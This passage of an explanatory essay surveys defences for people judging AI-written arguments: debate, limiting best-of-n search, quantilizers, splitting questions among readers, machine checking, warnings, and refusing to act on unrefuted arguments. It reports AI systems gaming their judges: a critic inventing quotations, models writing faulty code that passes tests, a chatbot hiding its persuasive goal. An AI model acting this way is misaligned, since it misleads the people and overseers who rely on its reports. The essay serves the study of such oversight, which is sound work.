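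The critic then learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. They capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which kept the training stable but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't make it honest, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

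When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing the first model to reply made the judge more accurate again, and the trained model solved nearly as many problems as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The replies relied heavily on bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

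## What else protects someone who must judge by reading?

Debate shows the judge an opposing argument, but the judge still has to read whatever both sides have learned to write. Other defences limit the search that produces the text or the amount that any one person reads. If a machine can check the claim, the judge may not need to be persuaded at all. Otherwise, somebody can warn the judge, or the judge can decide beforehand not to act on certain kinds of argument.

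### Searching less hard

Best-of-n can return a text only if the model writes it at least once in n attempts, so the search makes any given text at most n times as likely as it is on a single attempt. When n is 100, a text that the model would write once in a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the judge in each search, even if it always gets the highest score and would fool the judge every time.

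The same limit applies to a whole class of texts, even if nobody knows in advance which texts belong to it. But it helps only against texts that are rare to begin with. It doesn't protect the reviewer who passes 2 percent of flawed reports, because a hundred times 2 percent is more than 100 percent. And a company that ran a million of these searches a day could still receive up to a hundred one-in-a-million texts daily.

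*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) applies this limit to a reward model's mistakes. If a reward model wrongly ranks 0.1 percent of pairs of ordinary drafts, it may be wrong up to 10 percent of the time when it compares the winner of a best-of-100 search with an ordinary draft.

More searching can therefore make the result worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In an invented example, 10 percent of a model's drafts are good, 0.1 percent are misleading but score higher than the good ones, and the rest are poor and score low. The table shows what best-of-n returns.

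| Drafts | Good | Misleading | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| 44 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% |

The developer should stop at 44 drafts. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as the number of drafts grows, which makes the best place to stop easier to find. But their method for finding it needs a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. For persuasive text, someone would have to work out which of the sampled arguments were misleading.

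Another protection is to stop always choosing the top-ranked option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a *quantilizer*, which ranks the options and then picks one at random from the top few percent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that if a quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent of some starting distribution, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of picking from the distribution without ranking. For the top 1 percent, the factor is 100. The bound holds because a text in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely to be picked as before, and the other texts are never picked.

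A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent of drafts has the same hundredfold limit as best-of-100, but that limit stays the same however many drafts the model writes. Sriraman and Block show that a developer can come very close to a quantilizer by drawing many drafts and choosing at random among the best-scoring ones. In the example above, a random choice from the top 10 percent would be good 99 percent of the time and misleading the other 1 percent, even with a million drafts.

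The developer has to choose the fraction well, though. If only 2 percent of drafts were good, a random choice from the top 10 percent would be poor 79 percent of the time. The guarantee also depends on the starting distribution. If training has already made misleading arguments common, a hundredfold limit on how much more likely selection can make them gives no protection.

Quantilizers have had mixed results in practice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested them on three computer games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a simulated figure was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game and did somewhat worse than imitation in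 the other two.

Carey also shows that the guarantee is best when the score errs by overrating things, as an easily fooled reader would. When readers underrate sound arguments for being unfamiliar, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem for conversations. If a persuader sends the best of 12 drafts at each of seven turns, the limits multiply, and a given series of replies can become up to 12⁷ (about 36 million) times as likely. All these limits also apply only to developers who choose to adopt them, so someone who wants to deceive the judge will keep searching.

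### Reading less at a time

Making an AI write slowly and briefly erased its lead over coached debaters. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method, proposed a much stricter limit in *universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as an argument that convinces them to sabotage their own project. More reviewers wouldn't help, because ten copies of that person who read the same argument would all be convinced.

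Christiano proposes splitting a question into pieces so simple that none could contain an attack. Each piece goes to a separate reader, and the group combines the answers without anyone seeing the whole. For example, "Was this event a cause of the Great Depression?" leads to the smaller question "When did it happen?" A reader can answer that without knowing the larger question.

If messages are very short, someone can test them all. A 10-bit message has 1,024 possible forms, and a tester who tried one every 30 seconds would finish in about eight and a half hours. A message of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms. Testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them, so the tester would have to hope the rest were harmless.

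Christiano estimated that one person could generate about 200,000 test questions in a year, and ten people about two million. He thought that if they concentrated on suspicious-looking questions, they could rule out attacks among 100 million (10⁸) random ones. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions contained no attack against a careful reader, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of seven or eight words. But he measures a question's simplicity by how likely it is to come up at random rather than by its length, so a longer question may be safe if it is very ordinary.

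These thresholds are intuitions, and a test could miss an attack whose effect on the reader shows only later. Readers must also forget each message before they see the next, because someone who remembers ten 10-bit messages has received one of about 10³⁰ possible sequences, the number at which Christiano stopped feeling safe. Human readers can't forget at will, but a fresh copy of a language model can read each message.

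The method also fails on questions that don't split. Christiano uses Wei Dai's example that people can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If no reader may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the group may not know French at all and can only recommend consulting a dictionary.

Many arguments have the same problem. Separate readers could confirm every date in a historical theory without any of them being able to notice that the dates don't support the theory. Someone has to judge how the parts fit together, and a persuader could target that person.

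Christiano accepts that the group will lose some abilities. He hopes it can make up for this with outside help, such as a human translator, though it would then have to decide how far to trust the translator. He leaves open whether enough of these limited readers could together solve arbitrarily hard problems.

Harmless pieces may also add up to a harmful whole. In one of his examples, the group first asks what the user wants and then asks what would best achieve it. Both questions look harmless, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the second step searches for the best way to achieve something the user doesn't quite want.

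### Checking instead of trusting

If a machine can check a claim, the judge doesn't have to be persuaded of it. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how well the proof reads or why anyone wrote it. The judge still has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted proved, but the theorem is usually much shorter than the proof.

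A check like this also still works against a large search. Suppose each report a reviewer reads may be the best of a hundred flawed drafts. The reviewer should then think a report that looks fine is only 54 percent likely to be sound. Now suppose every report must also pass an automatic check that passes all sound reports but only one in 10,000 flawed drafts. The chance that any of the hundred flawed drafts passes is about 1 percent, so a report that looks fine and passes is about 99 percent likely to be sound.

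Most checks are weaker than this. Running tests on a program shows only that it passes those tests, and models trained on human approval have learned to write faulty programs that pass simple ones. The developer can add harder tests and hide some from the model, but a program can pass them all and still not do what the user needs. Fact-checking catches invented evidence but misses true, one-sided evidence, which GPT-4o used to keep promoting conspiracy theories after researchers told it to be accurate.

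For many questions, there is no way to check the answer. Sriraman and Block write that in the vast majority of real settings, answers can't be verified against a known right answer, which is why developers rely on learned reward models.

Moral questions are a clear case. Suppose an AI system recommends building a dam that would give a region cheap electricity and flood a village. Engineers can check the cost and the height of the water, but no instrument can measure how much the villagers' homes should count against other people's bills. A philosopher could turn the recommendation into a formal proof and confirm it with a proof assistant, but the villagers would then dispute the premise that sets the value of their homes. If a developer instead trained the AI on philosophers' grades of its moral arguments, it would learn to write arguments that philosophers find convincing.

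Strategic questions do eventually get answers, but often too late. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty may not learn for ten years how it works out, and will never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Partial checking still helps. If an adviser has to separate checkable claims from judgments, the judge knows which parts to be suspicious of. But people may give too much weight to the parts they can check. The dam's cost may dominate the discussion just because it has a precise, verified figure and the loss of the village doesn't.

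### Warning the reader

A developer can retrain an AI judge on texts that fooled other judges. People are harder to retrain, but it is easy to tell them what they are about to face. In August 2026, the European Union began requiring companies to tell users when they are interacting with an AI system.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this reduces persuasion. They chose 60 policies on which AI had been relatively persuasive in earlier research, and had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among the third of participants who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among the third who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among the rest, who saw the label together with the chatbot's actual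 instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 30 percent of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. But participants hadn't known what the chatbot was trying to do.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a much less specific warning works about as well. They warned participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's political views by 48 percent, give or take about 11 points. In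 the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

The two results are consistent if knowing that the AI may have a motive protects people. The general warning and the disclosed instructions both convey this, but the label doesn't. The absolute effects in the American experiments were small, though, partly because the conversations there moved people less to begin with. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in one experiment and about 3 in the other.

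Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a longer preparation, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy example answers and choose the replies that a reward model would prefer. Afterwards, each participant met one of three AI persuaders, which asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel. Among the 274 participants, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent compared with watching a video about the history of AI. This would lower a 50 percent chance of giving in to about 37 percent. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. For now, there is little reason to prefer a tutorial to a few sentences of warning.

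Warnings may work by making people argue back. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. By contrast, the people Tomaino studied argued back less when they simply believed they were talking to an AI. In pilot studies, many people explained that an AI can't hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in its code.

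That belief overlooks that raising an objection makes the person think of it, even if it does nothing to the AI. Nobody seems to have tested a warning that tells people to argue back anyway. The effect may also depend on the topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations about conspiracy theories were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human.

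All these figures come from people who had just seen the warning for the first time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to such notices, as they have to many others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, disclosure more readily changed how people rated AI-generated content than what they selected or shared. A notice about intent also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and an operator with something to hide has reason to misreport that intent. The general warning avoids this problem because anyone can give it, including a school or the judge's employer.

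A more serious problem is that warnings may weaken good arguments as much as bad ones. Suppose an accurate argument and a misleading one each move readers by 12 points, and a warning halves both effects. Readers are misled less, but they also learn less, and they are no better at telling the two arguments apart. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate did better in this respect, since it mainly weakened the model's case for conspiracy theories.

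Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which suggests it didn't make them suspicious of everything. But the experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether warned readers would still accept a correct argument about a matter of fact. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favour stronger penalties against it. An honest health campaign that disclosed its aims might face the same reaction.

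Fan and colleagues' study provides slight evidence that prepared readers can discriminate between requests. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave the charity $72 on average, compared with $62 from those who hadn't, and gave the persuader with no stated cause $43, compared with $61. However, fewer of the people who took the tutorial gave to the charity at all, and these averages come from small groups.

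### Declining to act on an argument

Judges can also protect themselves by refusing to act on some arguments, even ones they can't answer. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read books of pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

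Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Many were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, for example, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. All of these theories had seemed practically proven, but at least some had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If somebody now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

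Alexander's justification also applies to filtered evidence: a reader learns nothing from an argument if a false one would have sounded just as convincing. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks that someone cleverer could talk most people into almost anything, and that they are right to reject whatever sounds weird.

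A judge who reads an AI's arguments may be in that position on every subject. Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests a way to check. The judge can ask the system for its best case for a conclusion and then, in a fresh session, for its best case against. If both seem unanswerable, the judge has learned that the system's arguments are no guide to the truth on that question. This requires a second reading, and it works only if the system puts the same effort into both cases.

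The policy also blocks true arguments. Suppose 5 percent of the strange conclusions that a judge can't refute are true. A judge who rejects them all is right 95 percent of the time, but will never accept a correct discovery that sounds strange. Alexander concedes this. He says people without this kind of caution are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to start considering it. He thinks a society needs a few of them.

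Trusting the experts doesn't always help either. A law student who commented on the essay had researched the history of American eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Someone who refused to be moved by clever arguments might have agreed with Butler, but anyone who deferred to the most respected legal and scientific opinion of the time would have sided with the majority.

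The policy also doesn't protect against conclusions that sound ordinary, such as "This code is safe to merge", which a reviewer hears every day. A persuader who knows that the judge rejects anything strange can ask for a series of small, familiar approvals instead.

A version with fewer drawbacks is to treat an argument the judge can't refute as a reason to investigate but not yet to act. The judge can put off the decision, look for a part of the argument that a machine or an independent expert can check, and see whether the argument still seems convincing a month later. Since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, waiting should remove some of the influence that didn't come from good reasons, though people forget good reasons too. Waiting also doesn't help when the argument is about something urgent, such as a dam that will supposedly burst tonight.
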